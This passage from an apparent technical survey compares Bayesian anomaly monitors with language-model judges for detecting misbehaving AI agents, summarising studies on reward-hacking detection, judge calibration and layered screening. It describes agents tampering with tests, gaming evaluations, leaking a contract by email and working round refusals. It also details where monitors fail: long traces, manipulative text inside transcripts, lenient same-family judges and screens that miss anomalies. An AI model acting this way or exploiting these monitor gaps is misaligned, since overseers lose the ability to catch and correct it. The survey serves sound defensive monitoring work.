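where $\hat H$ is the average log-likelihood of held-out normal data. Nalisnick and colleagues report that their test worked in several of the difficult cases, though not all. It can't help when unusual behaviour has an ordinary likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds a check on whether an item lies in a region that contains a meaningful share of the total probability, since a region can have a high density but be so small that normal data almost never fall in it.

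Language models have this problem too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated posts from online newsgroups as normal and sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar. When they scored text by its likelihood under the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.008, so almost every film sentence looked more normal than almost every newsgroup post. Length is a likely cause, because a short sentence has fewer tokens contributing to its total surprisal. Reversing the score wouldn't be a general solution, because with full film reviews as the unfamiliar text, the unreversed score had an AUROC of 0.755.

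Zhang and colleagues solved the problem on these datasets with a likelihood ratio:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

The score divides the original model's probability for a text by the probability from a copy trained further on normal text. Rare words and extra length affect both probabilities, so much of their effect cancels. The AUROC rose to 1.000 for both the film sentences and the full reviews.

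For an agent, the tuned model could learn from normal traces, and the original could serve as the broad alternative hypothesis that a Bayesian monitor needs. The original model puts most of its probability on plausible text instead of spreading it evenly over all possible words. But these experiments separated whole topics and styles of writing. Detecting a misdirected email is much harder because it differs from a normal one in only a few tokens.

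### What the networks gain and lose

A sequence model can use much more of the past than a Markov chain and can process the text of a call without anyone defining states. Evidence on whether the longer memory helps is mixed. Huang and colleagues compared how well their recurrent network and a model that ignored the order of steps predicted failures. The recurrent network did better on two benchmarks, by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points of AUPR, and worse on the other two, by 2.4 and 1.8. They attribute their method's advantage over older detectors to training on outcomes and using full records of each step instead of short activity codes.

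The drawback of a neural network is that its score doesn't show what caused an alarm, whereas a Markov chain shows which transition did. Du and colleagues had to build a separate diagram of normal workflows so that people could diagnose DeepLog's alarms.

PrefixGuard partly solves this by converting what its network has learned into a finite automaton, a diagram in which each event leads from one state to the next. The diagrams averaged 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark, and kept about 91% of the network's AUPR. The researchers also used one to check whether a customer-service agent followed five rules, and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. But the events in the diagram have no predefined meanings, so a person still has to compare them with the original trace.

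Most of these networks also don't indicate how much data supports a probability. A Markov chain with a Dirichlet prior gives weaker alarms when data are scarce, but a standard network has no such adjustment built in. Training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ can reveal some of this uncertainty, but networks trained on the same traces may all make the same mistake.

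## How well does a language model judge a trajectory?

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that assesses whether something is wrong with a trajectory. Unlike the networks described so far, it can do this without first learning from recorded traces, relying instead on knowledge from its original training on large amounts of text.

### From a transcript to a score

A program gives the judge a prompt that contains the transcript and a question, then turns the answer into a number. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for reward hacking, which they define broadly as satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. Their program joined the task, the agent's messages and its tool calls in their original order. The prompt described reward hacking and gave examples, such as tampering with tests. It asked the judge to reason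 carefully and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the transcript flagged. A probability of at least 50 counted as an alarm.

For the records agent, the judge would receive the employee's request, each tool call and each result. If the agent had also emailed the contract to a stranger, the judge might output 90.

Instead of asking for a number, the program can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

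$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

One can also ask the language model the same question several times and use the share of yes answers, as *AgentLTL* (2026) did with five samples per trace.

The choice of method affects how reliable the score is as a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers, where a judge had to choose the better answer in each pair. Stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, and token probabilities by 0.27, because most token probabilities were close to 0 or 1. These results may not hold when a judge assesses a single trajectory.

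A judge's accuracy also depends on which parts of the transcript it sees. On 800 transcripts, Quan and colleagues found that removing the agent's written reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. But on a larger set, removing it raised the AUROC of a much smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, so the reasoning may have misled the weaker model. Both judges did poorly when they saw only the reasoning, with AUROCs of about 0.65. When Qwen 3.5 Flash picked out suspicious excerpts and then judged only those, its AUROC was 0.958. This fell to 0.879 when a weaker model chose the excerpts.

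Because the transcript is part of the prompt, text inside it can also manipulate the judge.

### Appropriate rather than common

A judge can use general knowledge of tasks and norms to flag an action that appears in no earlier trace. For example, it can flag an agent that emails a contract to a stranger when asked only for a summary, even without a past example of such a leak. It can also classify an agent's first calendar call as harmless if the employee asked for a meeting, even though the call has high surprisal.

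A judge therefore mainly tests whether an action is appropriate to the task, whereas the score $S$ measures how rare the action is. This helps detect harmful habits that $S$ misses. For example, a judge could flag the bank details attached to the records agent's summaries the first time it reads one of the traces.

A language model's general knowledge doesn't include a company's private arrangements. The stranger might be a contractor who receives every maintenance summary, but the judge can't take this into account unless the prompt includes it. A single trace also doesn't show whether the behaviour is new. If the records agent usually runs one search and starts running thirty sensible ones, each trace may look acceptable even though the agent's behaviour has clearly changed.

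### A judge trained on planted errors

A developer can also train a language model specifically to judge trajectories. In TrajAD (February 2026), Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They first built TrajBench, a set of 63,484 trajectories from 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical settings. Half of the trajectories are anomalous, and the normal ones came from AgentBank, a collection of expert runs.

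To create an anomaly, the researchers planted an error in a normal trajectory, preferably at a step in the middle. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the error had really happened. They used three types of error in roughly equal numbers:

| Type | What goes wrong | How it might look in the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Faulty reasoning or a wrong action | It reads the contract for the wrong building |
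| Process inefficiency | The agent finishes, but with a useless loop or detour | It opens the same contract twice |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished | It keeps searching after it has sent the summary |

The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so they knew where each one was. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the recorded error type in 96.2% of cases and the recorded location in 94.5%.

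TrajAD, the trained judge, gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step, so the agent can return to that step instead of starting again. Liu and colleagues compared it with four models that had no special training, using trajectories held back from TrajAD's training data.

| Judge | Parameters | Macro-F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-Mini | 4 billion | 30.7% | 3.3% |
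| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 4 billion | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for anomalous trajectories and the F1 for normal ones, so random guessing would score about 50% here. For exact localisation, a judge had to name the right step and describe the error in wording similar to the reference. Requiring the description lowered scores considerably. In preliminary tests that checked only the step number, scores reached about 71.5%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to models guessing the step without recognising the error. But the similarity measure compared strings of characters, so it may also have penalised untrained models that found the error and described it in their own words.

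Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but their evidence is thin because they tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. The study therefore doesn't show that the strongest models fail. One general-purpose judge reached an F1 of 0.95 in Advani's tests on other data.

Training on labelled errors also differs from learning what is normal. It is supervised classification, like teaching a filter to recognise spam from labelled emails. TrajAD may have learned signs of how the researchers made the anomalies, since a language model had rewritten the end of each one. Its macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 training samples and fell to 81.8% with the full training set.

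To test whether the training would transfer, the researchers trained TrajAD on four of the five areas and tested it on the fifth, tasks in simulated physical settings. Macro-F1 was 83.1%, compared with 70.9% for the untrained model and 83.8% for a version trained on all five areas. Exact localisation transferred less well, at 38.3%, compared with 11.5% for the untrained model and 52.5% for the version trained on all five. This is good evidence that TrajAD can handle a new kind of task. However, the researchers planted the same three types of error in every area, so the test doesn't show whether it can handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

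### Untrained judges and reward hacking

RH-Detect, published in October 2026, combines eleven public datasets with 92,761 entries and sorts the behaviour into six categories. Quan and colleagues tested six models, without extra training, on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets, after excluding transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain agents that use tools over many turns. Most of the other transcripts are answers to self-contained tasks.

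| Judge | AUROC, all | False-positive rate | AUROC, MALT and TRACE | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 0.871 | 0.805 |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before the researchers could test it on MALT. Its AUROC on the other five datasets was 0.960.

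The best results are strong for models that had no training for this task, but four of the five judges in the table had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the tool-use traces than on the other datasets. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, did better on the tool-use traces, but it generally scored innocent transcripts too high.

Quan and colleagues warn that the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not have caused the gap. The length limit removed 153 of MALT's 572 transcripts, and the judges might have done even worse on those.

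Accuracy also varied by category. The four stronger judges were at least 98% accurate on reward tampering, such as replacing a test with one that always passes. They were 90% to 92% accurate on deception and 79% to 92% accurate on evaluation gaming, such as supplying an answer copied in advance instead of a working program. They were only 54% to 72% accurate when the agent interfered with the surrounding software, though this category had 43 transcripts.

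Training was less reliable in this study than in the TrajAD study. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the change in individual tests ranged from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140. Training on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking gave an AUROC of 0.999 on similar questions and 0.492 on open-ended transcripts. A judge can apparently learn the features of a dataset without learning to recognise the misconduct.

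### Training for calibrated decisions

Training can reward a judge for the probability it gives as well as for the right verdict. In a smaller experiment, Quan and colleagues used the reward

$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for reward hacking and 0 otherwise. If 30% of transcripts like this one involve reward hacking, an answer of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while 0.5 earns 0.75 and 0 earns 0.70. The honest probability therefore pays best. On a dataset left out of training, the AUROC rose by only 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

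Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, was also trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. It takes a set of questions about a transcript and, in a single call, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of a written verdict. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 7,193 cases from 44 benchmarks, covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and obedience to instructions planted in a tool's output. Most cases are single responses or short exchanges, so the study is weaker evidence about long trajectories.

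With one standard question per benchmark, Jev's median AUROC was 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where this question applied. More specific questions added only 0.006. But the standard question already named the failure to look for, and so did the RH-Detect prompt. Neither study tests an open question such as "did anything go wrong?", which a judge would need to detect misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

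Jev ranked cases better than it estimated their probabilities. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by stated probability and compares each group's average prediction with what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ is the group's average stated probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of the group that were failures. Jev's error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Single benchmarks have so few cases that even a perfectly calibrated model would get 0.074 by chance.

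Pooling results across benchmarks hides errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge assigns a 30% probability of failure to every case in two equally large benchmarks, whose true failure rates are 10% and 50%. Its pooled error is zero, but it is off by 20 percentage points on each benchmark. Jev's errors were mostly of this kind, since its average probability differed from a benchmark's failure rate by a median of 12.5 points.

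A judge has no obvious way to learn the base rate of anomalies from one transcript. If its probabilities are well calibrated on a test set where half the traces are anomalous, an answer of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one trace in 1,000 is anomalous in deployment, the same answer should mean a probability of about 0.9%.

An operator can choose an alarm threshold from labelled examples without correcting the probabilities. Doing so with ten labelled cases per benchmark raised Jev's median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, it lowered F1 by 0.025, so ten cases may be too few. Jev's confidence was still useful for choosing which decisions to check. Jev's median accuracy was 93.3% on the half of decisions where its probability was furthest from 50%, compared with 79.3% overall.

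Some of Jev's apparent errors were faults in the labels. One benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model gave in to a user's opinion, but its labels recorded only whether the answer was correct. When Guo and colleagues showed Jev the true answers, its AUROC on these labels rose from 0.540 to 0.941. They then relabelled the cases by whether the answer had moved towards the user's opinion. On the new labels, showing Jev the true answers lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288, because it had started to judge the answers by whether they were correct.

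In other cases, Jev lacked the facts needed to tell what counted as a failure. On a privacy benchmark, its AUROC was 0.79 when it had to infer which details were secret and 0.95 when it was given a list of them.

### Overconfident judges

General-purpose judges are often worse calibrated than Jev. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o mostly gave confidences of 90% to 100%, although they were right much less often. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was between 39 and 47 percentage points, depending on how its confidence was obtained. GPT-4o is now old, so these figures may not apply to current judges. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100% and usually multiples of five.

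Round numbers limit an operator's choice of threshold. If a judge gives a probability of 95% to 200 traces and 90% to another 800, the operator can review 200 traces or 1,000, but has no good way to pick the worst 500.

### The same transcript, a different verdict

A judge may also give different verdicts when asked the same question again. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0, it should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed in repeated trials. At temperature 1, the rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% respectively, but one question still had a rate of 50%. The remaining changes probably come from tiny numerical differences in how the provider's computers process requests.

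Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time on some trace and its verdicts are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands the trace and is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this kind of error in essay marking. Each judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient in its own way, so repeated marking made the score more precise but didn't correct the bias.

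### Agreement with people

Researchers often check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The share of matching verdicts can look impressive when nearly all traces get the same label, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

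*AgentLTL* shows how much raw agreement and kappa can differ, though it compared a judge with an automatic check rather than with people. Both assessed whether the tool results in a trace supported the agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the check accepted 20.9%, so random verdicts in those proportions would agree 75% of the time. The figures also imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so most of the answers the judge accepted had failed the check.

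A language model may agree poorly with human labels because the task is difficult for people too. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the errors in 42 agent trajectories. The people agreed with each other on 86.8% of the labels (kappa 0.47), and the model agreed with them on 88.0% (kappa 0.54), so the model did about as well as a second person.

Judges do much better with precise criteria. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge checked 100 trajectories of phone-operating agents against a list of requirements and agreed with people 95.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge a list of subgoals and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. An operator of the records agent would probably get more reliable answers by asking "Did any email go to someone other than the employee?" than by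 asking "Did the agent behave well?" However, like ProbGuard's predicates, precise questions cover only the dangers that someone has foreseen.

### Long traces and their cost

Even a clear question can be hard to answer if the evidence is spread over a long log. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human reviewers on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well with the reviewers on whether an agent had read the required files or damaged its environment. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action from start to finish.

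The effect of session length varies greatly between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop. An operator therefore has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used on.

A trajectory's length may matter less when the judge is told exactly what to look for. On one set of privacy trajectories, Jev's AUROC was 0.944 for the shorter half and 0.802 for the longer half. When Jev was given a list of the secrets, the figures were 0.987 and 0.962.

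*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further risks when a judge compares two trajectories. The judge may prefer the longer one even if the extra steps are useless. It may also miss a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a wrong value passed to a real one. A wrong value can be the only thing unusual about a trajectory, as in the records agent's email to a stranger.

Monitoring long traces during a run also takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each. A judge that reads the trace once at the end processes 50,000 tokens, but one that rereads the whole trace after every step processes about 2.5 million. Checking every ten steps, as TrajAD can do, reduces this to 275,000 tokens but may delay an alarm by up to nine steps. Providers can reduce the computation by storing the results of earlier processing.

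A single reading can cost very little. Quan and colleagues spent less than $5 to run one judge on about 5,000 transcripts, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Guo and colleagues calculate that Jev cost $0.30 on 19 benchmarks where the original judges would have cost $18.96. Part of the difference arises because some benchmarks used expensive models. Compared with a cheaper judge on every benchmark, Jev was 12 times cheaper rather than 63. Jev's median response time was 0.31 seconds, somewhat shorter than that of the general-purpose judges in Advani's study.

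### When the judge resembles the agent

A company may use the same language model as agent and judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it was attributed to them than when it was not. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. Asking an agent in the same conversation whether its next step is safe is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check.

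Models may also judge responses from their own family more leniently. *CAREBench* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT models judge responses in a test of child safety. Each judge was modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from the judge's own family, after the study adjusted for the judges' strictness and the quality of the responses.

A judge from a different model family should avoid this leniency, and hiding which model acted may also help. Neither precaution removes errors that the two models share for other reasons. If both have learned that a good assistant keeps trying after a refusal, the agent may look for a copy of the restricted annex and the judge may classify this as diligence.

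## Do Bayesian methods or language models suit the task better?

Bayesian methods and language models can be used together. A language model is a probabilistic sequence model, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. Bayesian inference is a rule for combining evidence, and it can use probabilities from any source, including a language model. An operator therefore has to choose both a source of probabilities and a method for combining them.

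### Can a language model add up evidence by itself?

If a language-model judge weighed the clues in a whole trace as Bayes' rule requires, a separate Bayesian calculation would add nothing. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism, since larger and more capable models across five families updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

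In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. The larger models were better at inferring an unknown quantity and occasionally matched the exact posterior. But the improvement didn't reliably carry over to predictions that depended on that quantity.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested language models on dice rolls and other random data whose underlying probabilities shifted over time. The models' updates looked roughly Bayesian, except that older evidence counted for less, as if each new step multiplied its weight by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, for example, evidence from 20 steps ago would keep 12% of its weight. Discounting old evidence is sensible when behaviour may have changed, but a judge shouldn't disregard a denied permission because it came early in the task.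 In an explicit Bayesian filter, the operator chooses how much to discount older evidence.

Jiang and Efroni's test used dice, which are much simpler than agent traces. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. For now, these results support keeping the arithmetic outside the language model when many weak clues matter.

### The case for each

A Bayesian monitor works best when an agent does the same job thousands of times and its misbehaviour shows up as many small signs. The monitor can limit false alarms however long it runs, and the operator can explicitly set the base rate and how heavily to weigh each type of error. Persuasive text in the agent's trace can't stop the monitor from raising an alarm.

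*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) weakens the usual objection that language-model agents can do too many different things for anyone to define states. It extracts compact state diagrams from positive example traces alone and uses them to predict next steps and failures, and to stop runs early. But a compact diagram mostly describes the order of steps, so it can miss the records agent emailing a stranger if the order stays the same.

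A language-model judge works best when there is no history or when the meaning of an action matters more than its frequency. It can assess an agent on its first day and a tool on its first use, and it can explain an alarm in words a manager understands. A specially trained judge such as TrajAD loses part of this advantage because it needs labelled errors for training.

| | Bayesian monitor with defined states | Language-model judge |
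|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Normal traces from this agent, and a model of misbehaviour for likelihood ratios | None to start, but some traces to set a threshold |
| Open-ended actions | Weak, unless someone finds states that are both common and detailed | Strong, because it reads the content of each call |
| Unforeseen behaviour | Flags what is rare, without knowing whether it matters | Can recognise unfamiliar harm, if the question is broad enough |
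| Calibration | Good if both probability models are right | Often overconfident, with no knowledge of the base rate |
| Accumulation over time | Exact, both within a task and across tasks | Uneven in long traces, and absent across tasks unless the operator supplies the history |
| Explanation | Shows which step or state raised the score | Gives reasons in plain language, though they may not be the real ones |
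| Cost and upkeep | Usually negligible to run, but needs refitting when the agent or its tools change | About 0.2 to 5 cents per trace in the test described below, and needs retesting when the judge changes |

Cost depends more on which language model is used as the judge than on whether one is used at all. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four language models checked 100 trajectories for nine types of failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with human labels 96.2% of the time and cost $0.17. GPT-5.4 cost $4.89 and agreed 96.4% of the time, only 0.2 percentage points more. The tasks were general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and high agreement is easy if most of the nine answers for each trajectory are "no".

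The table can't show which approach detects more unusual behaviour, because few researchers have tested both approaches on the same traces and then on traces from another source. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited eleven detectors of both kinds. Six had no test on a different benchmark, and the other five had only a partial one.

### The records agent in two jobs

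Suppose the records agent sends a monthly maintenance summary for each of 2,000 buildings. It repeats the same four steps 24,000 times a year: search, read, summarise and send. A small Markov chain with separate states for emails sent inside and outside the company suits this job well. Deviations from this routine are rare, so an alarm is likely to be informative, and CUSUM can detect a gradual rise in the number of contracts opened per task.

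The main argument against having a judge read all these summaries is the number of false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 3% of normal traces would raise 720 a year. Price is a smaller concern, at a fifth of a cent per summary, or about $48 a year. The judge would be better used to read a sample of traces before the operator accepts them as the baseline. It could then notice the bank details that the agent attaches to every summary, which the Markov chain would learn as normal.

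Now suppose an employee asks the same agent to find out why maintenance costs have doubled and to suggest what to do. The agent might open four hundred contracts, write a program to compare them, consult suppliers' websites and ask for access to the restricted annex. Almost every trace of a task like this is new, so a high surprisal is weak evidence of a problem. A judge can relate each step to the question. Reading four hundred contracts makes sense here, but reading the directors' salaries probably doesn't.

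A Bayesian layer is still useful in open research, because some events mean roughly the same thing in any task. It can count refusals that the agent tried to get round, emails to new addresses and uses of credentials that the agent found by itself. One such event may have a good explanation, but the same event in eight of the last ten tasks is worth investigating. A judge that reads one trace at a time would miss that pattern.

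### A cheap screen before the judge

In the simplest way to combine the methods, a statistical model scores every trace. Those that score above a low threshold go to a language-model judge, which decides whether to raise an alarm. Any fast detector can do the initial scoring, including a Markov chain or Advani's Trajectory Guard.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 traces a day, ten of them anomalous. The screen passes on 80% of the anomalies and 5% of the normal traces. Of the traces it receives, the judge catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 4% of the normal ones.

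| | Traces the judge reads | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 9.0 | 400 |
| Screen, then judge | 508 | 7.2 | 20 |

Total recall is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Improving the judge can't raise it above 80%, because the judge never receives the 20% of anomalies that the screen misses. The screen reduces the number of traces the judge processes by 95%, and in this calculation false alarms fall by the same proportion. The real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the judge is more likely to flag a normal trace if the screen has flagged it.

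The multiplication also requires the 90% to be the judge's recall on anomalies that the screen has passed on. If it is the judge's recall on all anomalies, total recall could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how much the two detectors' misses overlap.

Dubey showed how much the result depends on the judge. In a simulation, he first assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. When his statistical monitor screened the steps first, the combination kept 82% of the detections that the judge would have made by checking every step, and used about 8% of the calls. He then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures with 5% false alarms. With these rates, the combination kept only 43% of the detections.

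The two detectors also failed on different kinds of cases. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which tool results had been corrupted. The monitor caught every corruption case in the same data. Dubey rightly takes this as an argument for combining them, but a screen is the wrong way to do so for corruption cases. If the judge can overrule the monitor, the system catches at most 18% of them. An operator could avoid this by letting the monitor raise certain alarms without the judge's agreement.

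A screen on a live agent can also call the judge too soon. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail with 847 text patterns on coding agents. It flagged 86% of the runs that went wrong, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still behaving properly. A judge called at that point would correctly find nothing wrong, so the screen has to keep running after the judge clears a trace.

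### Google's layered system

Google uses this design in Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a lightweight layer scans all of an agent's logs for statistical outliers, and a language model then examines the unusual sessions. In difficult cases, the system can also analyse individual tool calls.

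Google's example is an agent that looks up a company's inventory. When someone requests the stock list in batches of 100, the agent keeps using one tool, each time with a new starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer detects the volume and repetition, and the language model classifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system reports critical resource exhaustion with a probability of 95% and recommends measures such as limiting how often this user can call the tool.

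The example illustrates the division of labour well, but the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted. In that case, its actions would be probable given the task, and the anomaly would be in the request. A stocktaker could also have a good reason to retrieve the whole catalogue, but the judge couldn't know that reason unless it appeared in the trace. Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies in their business in ordinary language.

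Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The analysis therefore can't be relied on to stop the first harmful action, but the customer's software could use its findings to block later calls.

Google Cloud's reference documentation defines the confidence score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. Google gives no measured detection rate, false-alarm rate or calibration test with this definition. Customers would need to check for themselves whether findings with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time.

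### When either check can raise the alarm

TraceAegis checks each trace against a statistical profile, then uses a language model to examine the traces that pass, rather than those that fail, so either check can raise an alarm. Liu and colleagues designed it to use only the log of tool calls and replies, without the agent's prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis first uses normal traces to learn the order in which tools are called, and gives each tool a level. In the clinic example, the tool that lists symptom keywords comes first, the one that recommends departments second, and the departments' tools share the third level. Tools on the same level can appear in any order, because a patient with ankle pain and anxiety might get the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first. TraceAegis then splits each trace into short units, one for each department, and a language model summarises similar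 units as rules, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

When a new trace arrives, a program checks whether each of its units has appeared before. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold. For example, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the program's check but should fail the language model's.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a procurement agent. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones, half with unfamiliar sequences and half with familiar sequences but the wrong content. The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for procurement, but the results table gives 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for procurement with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 alone, without the learned profile, scored 0.850 for the clinic and 0.842 for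 procurement.

The procurement results show what each part contributes. Every figure is the number of anomalies caught out of 150.

| Language model | Unfamiliar sequence: model alone | With TraceAegis | Wrong content: model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 64 | 150 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48 | 150 | 69 | 109 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 134 | 150 | 13 | 130 |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 | 150 | 86 | 129 |
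| DeepSeek-V3 | 143 | 150 | 84 | 130 |

With the learned order, TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence, whichever of the five language models it used. Detecting wrong content still required a capable model, but the rules helped with all five. The published precision and recall imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 7% of normal procurement traces with DeepSeek-V3 and 22% with Gemma. Without the rules, Gemma wrongly flagged fewer than 1%.

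Bad rules can make a language model perform worse than it does with no rules. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels and summarised whole traces instead of short units, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 on the clinic traces fell from 0.948 to 0.499, below the 0.865 it had scored with no rules. The summaries had mixed unrelated visits, such as gynaecology and oncology, into one pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies, but Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

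These are the best published results for a combination of this kind, but they come from agents with fixed workflows and from anomalies that match the two checks. TraceAegis also has no equivalent of a prior. It treats a unit that has never appeared as an anomaly whether the baseline contains ten normal traces or ten thousand, so a new agent could cause many false alarms. Since new traces can only add permitted relationships, one bad trace in the baseline makes its pattern acceptable until someone removes it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* lists the need for separate templates for each scenario as a further limitation.

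### A language model inside a Bayesian filter

The two methods can also be combined, with a language model reading the agent's steps and a Bayesian filter doing the calculations. In the simplest version, the model gives each step a label from a fixed list, such as "email to the requester", "email to an outsider" or "second attempt after a refusal", and the filter counts these labels as it would count tool names.

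A language model could draft ProbGuard's list of predicates for an expert to check. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that language models should help translate requirements into formal rules and suggest what may happen next, while a formal monitor controls enforcement. The paper sets out a vision and contains no measurements.

Alternatively, the language model can supply probabilities. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses its probability for each hidden state in place of the likelihood that a normal Bayesian filter needs. A simple update of this kind is

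$$b_t(j) \propto q_t(j)^{\eta} \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}$$

As in a hidden Markov model, $b_t(j)$ is the probability of state $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The new term, $q_t(j)$, is the probability the language model assigns to state $j$ after the latest step. Setting $\eta$ below 1 reduces the effect of overconfident answers.

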